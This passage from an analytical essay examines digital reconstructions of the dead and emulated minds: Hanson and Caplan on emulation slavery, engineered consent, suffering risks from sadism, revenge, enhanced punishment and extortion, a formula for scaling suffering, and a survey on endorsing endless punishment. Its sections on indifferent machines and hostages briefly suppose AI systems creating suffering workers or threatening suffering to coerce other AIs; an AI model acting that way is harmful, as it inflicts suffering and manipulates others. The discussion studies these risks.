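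Caplan and Hanson also disagree about docility. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan says that docile slaves earn their owners more because the owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson replies that docility is a poor trait in a worker who has to be creative or persuade people. He argues that if owners badly need docility, rebellion must be frequent and costly, and if they get it, they give up other qualities, so free workers have an advantage in both cases. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson adds that his reading on workplace productivity turned up nothing to suggest that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations, and Caplan pointed him to the literature on the economics of slavery in general.

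Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's blog, raised a practical difficulty with supervising copied workers. If copies run about a thousand times faster than people, an owner who checks on them once a day sees them once every three or four years of their own time, which is closer to sending out a ship a few centuries ago than to running a plantation. An owner could appoint an emulated overseer, but McCluskey expects such a manager to sympathise with the workers. However, Caplan notes in a different context that plantation owners picked overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an owner of copies would need to find only one such overseer to copy.

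History supports Hanson less than he first claimed. He had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) corrected this to at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. It also disputed the suggestion that weak credit markets might explain why American owners didn't convert slaves into debtors, since well-developed credit markets financed the purchase of slaves. Hanson is still right that most people in history were not slaves, but most people in South Carolina were, and they worked in a competitive export industry.

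In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson writes that he had thought the main harm of Southern slavery came from threats of pain to get more simple work done. He came to doubt this after reading a collection of advice that Southern slave owners gave each other. If his doubt is justified, a model built on profit leaves out part of what masters do with power.

Hanson's remaining defence fails for the dead. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. He pictures them as well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Volunteers can ask about conditions before they agree, but a dead person whose brain is already in storage can't, and nobody has to persuade or kill them to get a scan. The same is true of a living person whose file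 is stolen, which Hanson treats as a serious danger.

Hanson gives the better account of a mature market, and Caplan gives the better account of its first owners. Caplan can be cheerful about this future because he doesn't think emulations would be conscious. He says they would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". Someone who accepts his economics but thinks the copies would be conscious would expect a much worse future.

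### Who would hire the dead

Nearly everyone who has died would be useless to the tax adviser's company. In Hanson's market, employers want copies of the thousand or so best workers, at first people at the peak of their careers and later young people who can still learn. Most of the dead left no preserved brain, and most of those who did died old. Their skills also go out of date, as the adviser's would after a few changes in the tax code. Hanson expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, so that younger ones outcompete them after a few centuries of subjective time.

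Reconstruction from traces makes this worse. A surgeon's letters and photographs record very little of how she operated, so a builder who wanted a surgeon would have to get the skill from another source, and the letters would then add nothing to the operation. The dead would also compete with volunteers, since Hanson expects some emulations to offer themselves "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. The one advantage of using the dead would be that they can't refuse or ask for a share.

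General AI is the larger obstacle to this kind of exploitation, because Hanson's scenario requires emulations to arrive first. *The Age of Em* assumes that when they do, other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. When Hanson spoke to io9, he relied on AI researchers who thought their fields had covered five to ten per cent of the distance to human abilities in twenty years, which implied another two to four centuries. That estimate is now out of date. Commercial language models, built without scanning a brain, write software, draft contracts and answer customers, while nobody is close to emulating a human being.

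The documented reconstructions already rely on general AI to do their work. Commercial language models wrote the articles published in Kiriluk's name, and they could write on the same subjects without any data about him. His data supplies the style, interests and name. RichieBot relies on a general model in the same way.

Hanson's wage argument doesn't depend on where the cheap worker comes from. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines that at first take only the jobs where they are strongest, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later they take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computers get cheaper. Emulations face the same competition as human workers. If a general system can give an hour of tax advice for 50 cents, a copy that costs $2 an hour to run loses money even if it works without rest or pay, so the company has no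 reason to switch it on.

When a reader asked why anyone would keep a copy running between tasks, Hanson answered that workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A firm might therefore want a dead employee back for what she knew about its oldest clients, which may be hard to learn elsewhere. But the firm would need that information only once, so it would hardly employ her for 8,000 hours a year.

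In the remaining kind of work, the customer pays for the worker's identity. A general system can write a competent crime novel for next to nothing, but a publisher who wants a new one by a particular dead author needs that author's name and manner. The same goes for film roles and endorsements, and companies already sell such work by the dead. The price doesn't fall towards the running cost, because a rival's equally good worker is still the wrong person. Whoever controls the name will ration it, as the company with the only file would, because ten new novels a week would soon make each one worthless.

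An imitation can do the work of a dead performer or writer, since the audience only hears a voice or reads a page. This may wrong the dead person and hurt the family, but it doesn't require a worker who suffers. Some customers, though, would insist on the mind itself, such as a widow who wants her husband back and not a likeness, or a firm that believes only its founder could run it. If conscious reconstructions ever become possible, these customers would pay well for a worker nobody could replace, so any protection that low wages give other copied workers would not apply.

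### Workers made to want the work

An owner might avoid coercion by running only minds that like serving him. He could search for them among many candidates, as Caplan suggests. A reader of Caplan's blog thought that this might also solve the moral problem, since some people surely enjoy servitude. The owner could also edit a mind until it is content. Hanson limits such editing to modest adjustments, but Turchin's method of tweaking a general model would make it routine.

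There is a serious case that consent counts even when it comes from a reconstruction designed to want its work. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, notes that designers could make minds far happier than people, or minds with desires that take very few resources to satisfy. A reconstruction that wants only to prepare tax returns could have everything it wants, and no earlier, freer version of it loses anything. People don't choose the genes and upbringing that give them their tastes either, yet those who love their jobs because their parents did can still consent to them.

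The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), reject such contentment as a justification for building these workers. They worry particularly about AI systems of human moral standing that are built with a desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their makers. They propose that anyone who makes a being of that standing should give it self-respect, a proper sense of its own worth, and the freedom to explore values other than those that suit the maker. On this test, the happy tax adviser's contentment isn't enough. She would also have to be able to see that her interests count as much as the client's, and to come to want something else.

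Their argument explains how parents differ from the owner of a file. A child brought up to love the family shop can grow up to hate it, but the owner can test for that change, delete every version that shows it, and restart from the last one that was happy with the work. An employee's agreement to an offer is some evidence that the deal suits her, because she could have turned it down. If the owner has already discarded the versions that would refuse, the remaining version's agreement is evidence only of how he chose.

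Copying can undermine consent even when nobody has edited the mind being copied. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may fail to protect digital minds when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass because the market wants compliance. Hanson's lawyer is a milder example. Her standards may be reasonable for her, but the person with the lowest standards supplies the most workers, so that person's standards determine the terms for the whole trade.

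Hanson is less worried about this. In his scenario, most emulations exist for a purpose and remember agreeing to it beforehand, and Hanson thinks this would make them more grateful to exist than people are. The argument has some force for a spur, a copy made for a short task, because she remembers deciding minutes earlier that a copy of her would do the job. But it holds only if nobody else can write her memories. Someone who reconstructs a person from traces could give the reconstruction a false memory of signing a contract.

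If the unionist had agreed while he was alive, that would be better evidence than anything his reconstruction could tell us, because the employer had no control over his tastes then. But it would cover only the uses he agreed to. A man who lets his old firm use his voice in a training film hasn't agreed to 12,500 copies of himself. Hanson's lawyer does agree to be copied, but decides about one copy at a time, on the assumption that its life will be worth living.

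## Arguments about deliberate cruelty and how far it could scale

Profit can explain why an owner would work a copy without rest, but not why he would hurt a copy that earns him nothing. Writers on suffering risks suggest other explanations, including sadism, revenge, the wish to punish, hostage-taking, and the indifference of a powerful machine. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls harm that a powerful being intends "agential" and harm that is a by-product of some large project "incidental". The motive also matters to someone worried about their own reconstruction, because revenge requires a particular victim and sadism does not.

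### Sadists and avengers

Some of the worst rulers of the last century enjoyed cruelty for its own sake. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) reports that Mao took pleasure in watching torture and in acting out what the victims went through. Althaus and Baumann group sadism with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, traits that tend to occur together and may be unusually common among political and business leaders. They fear that advanced technology would let a sadist in power cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Death limits what a torturer can do to one victim, but the owner of a conscious program could restart it from a saved file as often as he liked.

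People can also inflict cruelty as public entertainment. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give the example of the Romans, who forced people to fight as gladiators. Sotala and Gloor also imagine online games set in vast simulated wars whose background characters can feel. Players of ordinary computer games already kill thousands of opponents each, so such a game could have far more victims than players.

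Anyone able to build a mind that suffers could invent one, so a sadist would not need to reconstruct a dead person. A famous or familiar victim might add to the thrill, but players of a war game don't need their enemies to have lived, and most probably don't need them to feel anything either. Sotala and Gloor cite an essay by West, who argues that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in factory conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and cheaper meat grown from cells could end the practice. By that reasoning, a game company would use characters that convincingly imitate suffering without feeling it. West accepts that the search for efficiency might still lead to games full of conscious characters, and some customers might insist on real pain.

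Revenge requires a particular victim, because a stranger's suffering would not serve the same purpose. On Hitler's instructions, executioners used piano wire to hang the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and filmed their deaths. According to Albert Speer, Hitler had the film shown over and over.

People have also taken revenge on the dead. In 1661, English royalists dug up Oliver Cromwell's body, hanged it and cut off the head. Unlike a corpse, a conscious reconstruction could feel such treatment. The avenger would only have to believe that it was the man he hated. If he were wrong, he would torture a new person who mistakenly believed he was the dead man. The avenger might also be satisfied with an unconscious imitation that begged for mercy, which would not suffer.

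Most people hate only a few others, so private revenge would not produce many victims. A movement that shared a grudge and regarded revenge as justice could produce far more.

### Retribution and the thousand-year sentence

Retribution is punishment that someone is thought to deserve for a past wrong, whether or not it prevents further wrongs. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked whether technology could make it more severe. A British court had just given life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved, beaten and murdered. Roache thought this punishment "almost laughably inadequate" compared with what the boy had suffered.

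Among other things, she suggested uploading the criminal's mind to a computer. She quoted Bostrom's observation that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would get through a millennium of thinking in eight and a half hours (more exactly, 8.8). An uploaded criminal could therefore serve a 1,000-year sentence in that time. A few more hours would allow several hundred years of rehabilitation, and this would all cost the taxpayer much less than a thousand years in a real prison.

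Roache doubted that this would ever be practical. The authorities would first have to be sure that uploading moved the criminal into the computer, rather than killing or merely copying them. The idea reached the *Daily Mail*, and in March 2014 she added a note saying that she did not advocate the methods she had described. Anders Sandberg, who was working with her on a paper on the subject, complained that reporters copying one another had made her "look like a ruthless retributionist".

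David Wallace replied under the original post that whips, racks and starvation diets could already make prison worse, and that Britain doesn't use them because it thinks such treatment is wrong. A country that has made that choice has already given up on making criminals suffer as much as their victims did, so a faster computer gives it no new reason to try. Owen Schaefer argued that extra years may benefit a prisoner who would still rather live them than not, and that years bad enough to harm him look like psychological torture.

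Roache answered that there might be room to make the severest sentences harsher before they became inhumane, and she wanted a debate about where the limit lay. In the Uehiro Centre's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies thought that a thousand years of simulated hard labour would do enough psychological damage to count as torture, even with no body to injure. He admitted that he had no principle for telling severe punishment from torture. Wallace's reply is the hardest to answer, and it doesn't depend on such a principle.

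Roache was writing about living criminals, but the idea extends easily to the dead. Sandberg remarked that a retributivist might think a prisoner who dies thirty years into a thousand-year sentence has evaded the other 970 years. A state could try to make him serve them by reconstructing him.

It is doubtful that this would punish the wrongdoer. If the dead man's letters don't settle whether he committed the crime, the builder of the reconstruction has to guess, and the court would then be punishing someone for a memory that the builder wrote. The prisoner would be innocent even if he felt guilty. Sotala and Gloor mention an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a killer's digital copy spends thousands of years in solitary confinement with one Christmas song on an endless loop, while the killer himself sits in an ordinary police cell and feels none of it.

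A brain emulation would more plausibly be the wrongdoer, since it would have memories from the brain that planned the crime. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) allows that science might one day help answer such questions of identity. He notes that before the discovery of DNA, there may have been no fact that could decide between two possible fathers except which of them behaved as one. Research on consciousness might likewise reveal a fact that links a person to only one successor, or to none on a computer.

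Copying would complicate punishment even if the emulation were the wrongdoer. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) includes prison sentences among the practices that an AI living a thousand subjective years in a day might unsettle, and raises the question of how many votes a being that divides into a thousand duplicates should get. Duplication creates the same puzzle for punishment. If an emulated murderer deserves thirty years and so does every copy, a court that started 10,000 copies would impose 300,000 years for one crime. If the copies share the sentence, thirty of them could finish it in a year, which hardly seems the same penalty. A retributivist who wants the punishment to fit the crime would do best to run a single copy, which limits how far retribution can scale.

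Fanatics may not respect that limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes people who combine absolute certainty with hatred of an "evil" outgroup and a willingness to use any means. They may believe that everyone in the outgroup deserves hell, and in a survey for the essay a minority in each country endorsed endless punishment. Advanced AI could enable them to build the hell they believe in. They would want to punish the actual sinners, so they would reconstruct dead people rather than invent new minds. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, although most left few traces or none. A regime could search dead people's messages for heresy and use the same messages to reconstruct the writers as prisoners.

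### Hostages

A criminal could extort a widow as a kidnapper would, by threatening to hurt a reconstruction of her dead husband. An imitation would be enough, because she couldn't tell whether the voice pleading with her belonged to anyone who feels. This depends less on future technology than any other cruel use of reconstructions.

The threat is weaker than an ordinary kidnapper's, because a kidnapper can hand the hostage back, while someone who promises to delete a file can keep another copy. Giving in would not assure the widow that the demands would stop, so she has good reason to refuse the first one. Someone could also threaten to revive a living enemy after death, but this would work only if the enemy expected the reconstruction to be them, or cared about it as though it were.

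Writers on s-risks worry more about extortion between powerful agents. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe a conflict in which one side is compassionate and the other is not. The callous side can threaten to create suffering because the compassionate side will give something up to prevent it. Any minds could serve as hostages, provided there were enough of them.

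Sotala and Gloor discuss how this kind of threat could make a safety measure backfire. Designers might give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails, and reducing suffering looks like a safe choice. Other powerful AIs would then have a reason to create suffering to control that AI. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the worst cases are those in which the target refuses and the other side follows through in order to be believed next time. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining.

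### Machines that do not care

An AI with no concern for suffering could cause it because it was useful. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have hit on pain because it is the simplest way to guide an animal's behaviour. An AI that builds millions of worker robots might make them capable of pain for the same reason. According to one theory in psychology, fear and anger prompt specific responses, such as running away, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers would need those specific responses, but it might leave out joy to keep the workers from developing skills and friendships of their own.

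None of those workers would need to resemble anyone who had lived. But mind crime could also involve the dead if an AI simulated them in order to study them. Althaus and Gloor include simulations of ancestral Earths among the things an indifferent AI might build for scientific purposes. An AI studying how people behave in a famine could invent the people, but one studying how a particular war began would have reason to simulate the people who began it. It might reconstruct a great many dead individuals as accurately as the traces they left allowed.

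An AI that cares about human values could also go wrong. Sotala and Gloor point out that if it had learned a complete description of what people value, a small, perhaps accidental, change could make it pursue the exact opposite. They report Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI such a description. They also warn that an AI that learns values by a faulty method might pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

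Reconstruction therefore adds little to the number of minds that sadists, extortioners and indifferent machines could torment, since they can nearly always use invented minds instead. But it does allow revenge and retribution against people who would otherwise be out of reach.

### How much suffering a budget buys

As a first approximation, the amount of suffering in any of these scenarios is a product of four factors:

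suffering = copies × speed-up × clock time × intensity

Speed-up is how many times faster than a brain the program runs, and intensity is how bad each moment is. If intensity is set to one for a fixed level of pain, the result is in years of that pain. Suppose the unionist's employer runs 10,000 copies of him at 1,000 times human speed for one day. Each copy lives through 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, and together they live through about 27,000 years.

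If running costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, a budget fixes the number of copies multiplied by their speed. If a copy costs $2 an hour at normal speed, as the tax adviser's did, the employer's day costs $480 million. For the same money he could run ten million copies at normal speed or, if the hardware allowed it, one copy at ten million times that speed. The formula gives the same total for both, 27,000 years, but many people would think it far worse to hold one person captive for longer than recorded history than to give ten million people a terrible day.

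At these prices a year of torment costs $17,520, so almost no one acting from spite could afford 27,000 years of it. If computing became a million times cheaper, a year would cost less than two cents and the employer's whole day would cost $480.

Speed would also make rescue difficult. If the police took a week to get a warrant, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that week as about nineteen years.

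Intensity is the least understood of the factors. In his exchange with Davies, Sandberg argued that people adapt to bad conditions better than we tend to think and find hope in small things, so a long captivity might grow less painful. A torturer could prevent this by resetting the copy to an earlier state. Sotala and Gloor raise the possibility that future technology could produce states worse than any biological brain can reach. They also note the widespread view that no quantity of minor pains is as bad as a moment of torture. On that view, the formula is useful only for comparing pains of similar severity.

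The formula shows how quickly copying and speed multiply suffering if the program can suffer, but it gives no reason to think that it can. If the program has no experiences, intensity is zero and so is the total. Kent notes that consciousness could depend on what a mind is made of as well as on how it is organised. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, disagreed on this point. One view was that experience depends on brain waves, which AI systems lack. Another was that broadly similar function is enough, which implied that digital minds would probably be possible soon. The employer would also need hardware that can run a human brain cheaply, which nobody can yet do at any price, and a whole day in which nobody stops him.

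### Whether identical copies add up

The figure of 27,000 years assumes that each copy's pain counts separately. If all 10,000 start from the same file, in identical simulated rooms, with no random inputs, they will think the same thoughts in step. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) discusses two views of such cases. Duplication holds that there are many experiences, and Unification holds that there is only one. On Unification, the employer's 10,000 copies suffer no more than a single copy would, which is about 2.7 years of pain.

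Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that an exact copy of a brain has its own experience in addition to the original's. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would be no objection to it on grounds of suffering. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

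He then applies this to the universe as a whole. If it is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, random processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, every possible pain would already exist, so torturing people would not add any. He thinks we should reject a view that makes cruelty harmless.

He also argues that counting identical experiences only once would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the early universe at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1, but we can trust our own reading because correct ones are vastly more common. If identical experiences counted only once, correct readings would no longer be more common. There are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing a reading of 3.1 as a reading of 2.7,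 and each would count once, so we could learn nothing about the temperature from a measurement.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff holds the opposing view. He imagines two identical brains at either end of an operating table, with identical sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts of the brains, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side without crossing the table at any particular moment. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along, and ultimately that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom replies that there were two separate streams of experience throughout.

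In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor named Bruno called Bostrom's argument from the infinite universe "wishful thinking", because it depends on rejecting a theory for its unwelcome consequences. He thought ethics could survive anyway, because some histories are rarer than others. His complaint is fair, since the universe need not be one where our choices matter. It has less force against the argument from evidence, since anyone who trusts a thermometer already relies on correct readings being more common than mistaken ones.

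Kent asks the same question about good lives, namely whether living one life N times is worth N times as much as living it once. He points out that copying one emulation would cost less than scanning N different brains. If identical lives count in full, anyone trying to create as much good as possible should copy a single person. Someone trying to create as much pain as possible could save money the same way.

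Even if Unification is true, it gives victims very little protection. It applies only to runs that are exactly alike, and the copies would diverge as soon as one of them heard a different word. A torturer who accepted Unification could get around it with almost no extra effort by varying the treatment slightly. He could also spend his whole budget on one very fast copy. Unification would matter more for accidental repetition, such as a backup machine running the same program in step with the main one.

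It isn't obvious how many minds there are in a case like the backup. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer made of copper wires in two lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, but inserting an insulating sheet along that line would let each half carry on by itself if the other received a different input. He concludes that one experience becomes two when the halves gain this independence, and that pulling them apart afterwards adds nothing. Duplicating single components doesn't create a second mind if the signals rejoin after each step. If the insulation lets signals through at random, he argues, the number of experiences can be a fraction, so "copies" in the formula need not be a whole number.

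Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives a reason to treat copies differently from people. If other copies exist, a deleted one can be restored from backup, so deleting it seems at worst like property damage. This may be right about deletion, but it doesn't apply to pain. If an employer tortures a copy and then restores it from the previous day's backup, the copy loses the memory of the torture but has still gone through it.

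Time raises a similar counting problem. Andreas Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* discusses whether felt time or clock time matters for welfare, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the question as open. Because both counting questions are unsettled, the employer's one day could amount to any of four totals.

| | Felt time counts | Clock time counts |
|---|---|---|
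| Every run counts | 27,000 years | 27 years |
| Identical runs count once | 2.7 years | 1 day |

Measuring suffering by clock time gives odd results for a program whose speed someone can adjust. If the employer slowed the computer to a thousandth of normal speed, a copy would have the same thoughts and pains in the same order, but an hour of torture would take six weeks and count as a thousand times worse. Felt time is the more reasonable measure here, and Duplication has the better arguments, so the largest figure in the table is also the most defensible, provided the copies can feel at all.

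### How likely such outcomes have to be

Twenty-seven thousand years of torment would be an atrocity, but it would fall far short of an s-risk. Everyone alive today collectively lives through that many years in less than two minutes. Sotala and Gloor reach the scale of an s-risk by considering space colonisation. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and humanity might one day colonise tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in history.

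Sceptics think this too speculative to act on. Althaus and Gloor reply that vast suffering could come about in many different ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. For example, if ten independent events each have a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 per cent.

The routes to large-scale cruelty against reconstructions are not independent, because all of them require software that can suffer and abundant cheap computing. If there were a 10 per cent chance that software can suffer, and each of ten routes then had an independent 2 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 1.8 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has a well-founded figure for any of them. However many routes are listed, the total cannot exceed the chance that their shared requirements are met.

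Some of the scepticism comes from optimism about people. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale could probably make its members' lives worth living, though he later accepted that competition might gradually eliminate everything worth caring about. The philosopher Carl Shulman imagined civilisations that devote part of their resources to producing pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible. If both took the same resources to produce, even a weak preference for kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor reply that there could still be an astronomical amount of suffering, especially if some agents created it for extortion.

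Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement had privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to future suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor agree that happiness will probably exceed suffering, but they think such an extreme ratio would need enormous evidence. The way people have used technology on animals is evidence against it. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, and industrial farms maltreat large numbers of animals to raise output.

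Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence about malevolent rulers is not strong. They call the links between such people and the wider conditions that make disasters likelier "fairly weak", partly because historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that working on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top priorities.

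A small or unknown probability of s-risk is a weak reason to make large sacrifices, but several of the proposed measures would be worth taking even if there were no s-risk. Althaus and Baumann want people seeking great power to be tested for malevolent traits, using tests that a clever candidate couldn't cheat. They also want to screen the first people whose brains are emulated, since copies of those people could have enormous influence. They acknowledge that a government could misuse such tests by branding its opponents psychopaths.

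Screening leaders would not stop a private owner from tormenting copies at home. Sotala and Gloor consider a future in which the makers of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy and set no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some people would use theirs for widespread cruelty. To prevent this, someone would have to inspect what private computers were running and distinguish a mind in pain from an imitation of one, which nobody yet knows how to do.

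## Surveys on endless punishment and on being reconstructed

A regime that reconstructed heretics to torment them would need supporters, and there is some evidence on how many people like the idea of endless torment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about this and kept the answers of 1,084. A much smaller American survey asked people whether they would accept being reconstructed themselves.

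### Who would create a hell

In the main question of the punishment survey, respondents used a seven-point scale to rate the statement "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". The stated purpose of creating hell was to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Anyone who chose 5 or higher counted as agreeing. Two similar statements followed, that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create such a system if able to.

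The headline figure includes only respondents who agreed with the statement and also gave certain answers to two further questions. Asked how long the most evil people should endure extreme pain, they had to choose "Forever" from eleven options that began with "Not at all". Asked what percentage of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, they had to set a slider running from 0 to 100 to at least 1 per cent, which would mean some 80 million people.

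| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The rule excludes many people who agreed that we should create hell. In the American and British samples, 18 to 20 per cent agreed with that statement, as did 51 to 57 per cent in the other four countries. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed, 25 per cent agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some of those excluded probably answered carelessly. Others, the researchers suggest, may see hell as a deterrent and want the threat more than the suffering.

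The slider answers are disturbing even without the rule. More than half of the 1,084 respondents thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought at least 7 per cent does.

### The dispute over careless answers

The researchers discarded about two-thirds of their respondents. They kept only people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, and gave an age between 18 and 110. An earlier question asked what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers dropped anyone whose answer to it, added to the percentage they later condemned to endless pain, exceeded 110 per cent. Someone who answered 80 per cent and then 60 per cent, for example, was excluded. The researchers allowed the extra ten points because some people make arithmetic mistakes and respondents could not go back to change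 the earlier answer.

When the essay appeared online, a reader noticed a supplementary table implying that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal unbearable pain. Three other countries had similar results. The reader found this too crazy to believe and suspected that someone had mixed up the results or that many respondents had clicked at random.

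One of the researchers replied that the table covered 2,980 people, almost everyone who took part, including those who failed the checks, and that readers should ignore it. In the filtered table, a quarter of the Chinese respondents put the share at 10 per cent or more. That table has 1,036 people rather than 1,084 because the team changed the wording of two questions early on and slightly fewer people answered the final versions.

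The reader accepted the correction but argued that if filtering changed the Chinese figures that much, the Chinese respondents must have been less careful on average than the British and Americans, and those who passed the filter probably gave noisier answers too. The reader suggested estimating carelessness from response times. A second researcher replied that they had not timed individual questions, and rejected the assumptions needed to model carelessness as a hidden trait. The three-part rule already made it very unlikely that a random clicker would count, and the headline shares stayed much the same when the team put back everyone who had failed the attention checks.

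A rough calculation supports the second researcher on random clicking. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, "Forever" is one of eleven options, and nearly every position on the slider is above 1 per cent. Someone answering at random would therefore meet all three conditions about 4 per cent of the time, so even a sample entirely of such people would fall well short of 19 to 25 per cent.

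But careless people don't always answer at random. Some agree with whatever they read, and "Forever" was the last option on its list. A respondent who habitually agreed and picked the last option, then left both sliders near the middle, would satisfy the rule and pass the sum check. The rule therefore protects less well against this habit than against random answering. If the habit is more common in some samples than in others, it would distort the comparison between countries.

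Another problem with that comparison is that the American and British respondents in these figures were recruited through the platform Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another platform, Positly. The choice of platform matters, since 39 per cent of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of an American sample from Positly, a figure much closer to those from representative surveys.

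The sample from each country is also small. With an average of 180 people per country, a figure of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points, even for a truly random sample. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents met the criteria, the lowest rate of any country. If each country supplied a sixth of the original sample, Pakistan's result rests on about 67 people, seven of whom count as wanting a hell under the three-part rule.

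One of the researchers mentioned the survey in another exchange, about whether the West or China would be the better steward of the future. The researcher gave 16 to 19 per cent for China and 10 to 14 per cent for the United States, and said that if the results held up, worries about eternal punishment would count against a future that China dominates. The data aren't strong enough to support that argument, but they make it likely that in each of the six countries, the minority endorsing endless punishment is larger than the usual few per cent of joke answers. A stricter sample of 748 people, which included only fluent speakers who wrote serious free-text answers and never gave percentages above 100, produced similar but somewhat milder results.

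### From a wish to an act

The survey had no questions about computers, reconstructions or the dead. A respondent who agreed that evil people should suffer forever may have had a living murderer in mind. A religious respondent may have taken the hell statement to be about whether hell is just, not whether people should build one. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has advocated building a hell, and they expect most believers to regard the idea as blasphemous. Religion can't fully explain the responses, though, because China was in the higher group and most people there are atheists or agnostics.

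The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have given their answers little thought. People who are paid per survey read fast, and many may have reduced the question to whether they are for or against evil people. Agreement with the hell statement still correlated modestly with sadism (0.25), as measured by a standard questionnaire, and with fanatical attitudes (0.26 to 0.37), such as the view that society should always uphold one's own core principles whether or not others agree. A correlation of 0.25 means that one measure accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so many people who want a hell are not unusually sadistic.

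Hardly any of the respondents could act on the wish, and most would meet resistance if they tried. Making people suffer takes money, accomplices and time, and each gives a person a chance to reconsider. The researchers argue that AI could remove these obstacles, and that with a powerful enough system, carrying out a preference might become as quick and abstract as filling in a questionnaire. They compare this with the bombing of Hiroshima, where the bomber's crew probably could not have killed the city's people by hand.

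This is a good reason to worry about the values of whoever controls such a system, but not to treat 11 or 25 per cent of a population as future torturers, since very few of them will ever control one. The researchers count only three states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output. The survey adds to the earlier argument about retribution because it implies that a leader who wanted to punish the dead could expect some approval at home, though we can't tell from it how many of those who approved would help.

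### Catherine and her friends

The best evidence on consent to reconstruction is an August 2023 experiment with 222 adults in the United States, recruited from online panels. They read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends see an advertisement for a service that would use her texts, recordings and images to "resurrect" her as a "virtual android" that thinks and looks as she did. Nobody knows whether she would have wanted this.

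Respondents rated how acceptable it would be, from society's point of view, for the friends to go ahead. They rated it again on the assumption that Catherine's parents agreed. Later, a randomly chosen half learned that Catherine had agreed to a reconstruction while she was alive, and the other half learned that she had refused.

| What respondents knew | Unacceptable | Neutral | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
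| Her wishes are unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
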